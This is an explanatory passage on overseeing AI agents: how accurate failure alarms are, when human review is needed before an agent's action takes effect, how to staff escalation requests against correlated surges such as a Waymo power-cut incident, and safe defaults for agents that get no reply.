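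Even a fairly accurate alarm for rare failures can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 tasks fail, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of the failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the successes. It flags 67 tasks, of which 18 are failures and 49 are successes, so only about 27 per cent of its warnings are correct. The alarm can still be useful, because a reviewer who checks those 67 tasks instead of all 1,000, and corrects the failures among them, reduces the number of failures from 20 to two. Cancelling flagged tasks automatically would be a poor use of the same alarm, since most of them had succeeded.

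### Handing over to people

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Programmers read a coding assistant's code before using it, which helps to explain why these assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. When a customer-service agent issues a refund, no one checks it first. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may therefore be good as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use.

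In an arrangement between these two, an agent can work alone and ask for help when a warning signal goes off. This saves most of the labour, but enough people must be free when the requests arrive. If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless cars asked for help once every ten hours, the fleet would make 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, they would keep between three and four people busy, and a staff of six could answer most of them quickly.

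The calculation assumes that requests are independent, as the simple calculation for voting assumes that errors are. If something unusual makes 300 cars ask for help within a few minutes, they create 600 minutes of work. Six people would need 100 minutes to finish it, and answering every car within five minutes would take 120 people. The average rate of requests, which seemed to justify a staff of six, doesn't show how many can arrive at once.

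A fallback that works well for one car that can't handle a situation can fail when many cars have the same trouble at once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut led many of its cars to request help at the same time. A power cut puts out traffic lights across a whole district, so every car there faces the same unusual situation, just when people most need the roads to stay clear.

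Engineers can plan for such surges by testing with hundreds of simultaneous requests, keeping extra staff on call, and letting one human decision apply to every car that sends the same request. They also need a safe default for an agent that gets no reply. A payment agent can leave the money where it is until somebody answers, but a car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance, so the car needs to be able to reach a safe place to stop without help.
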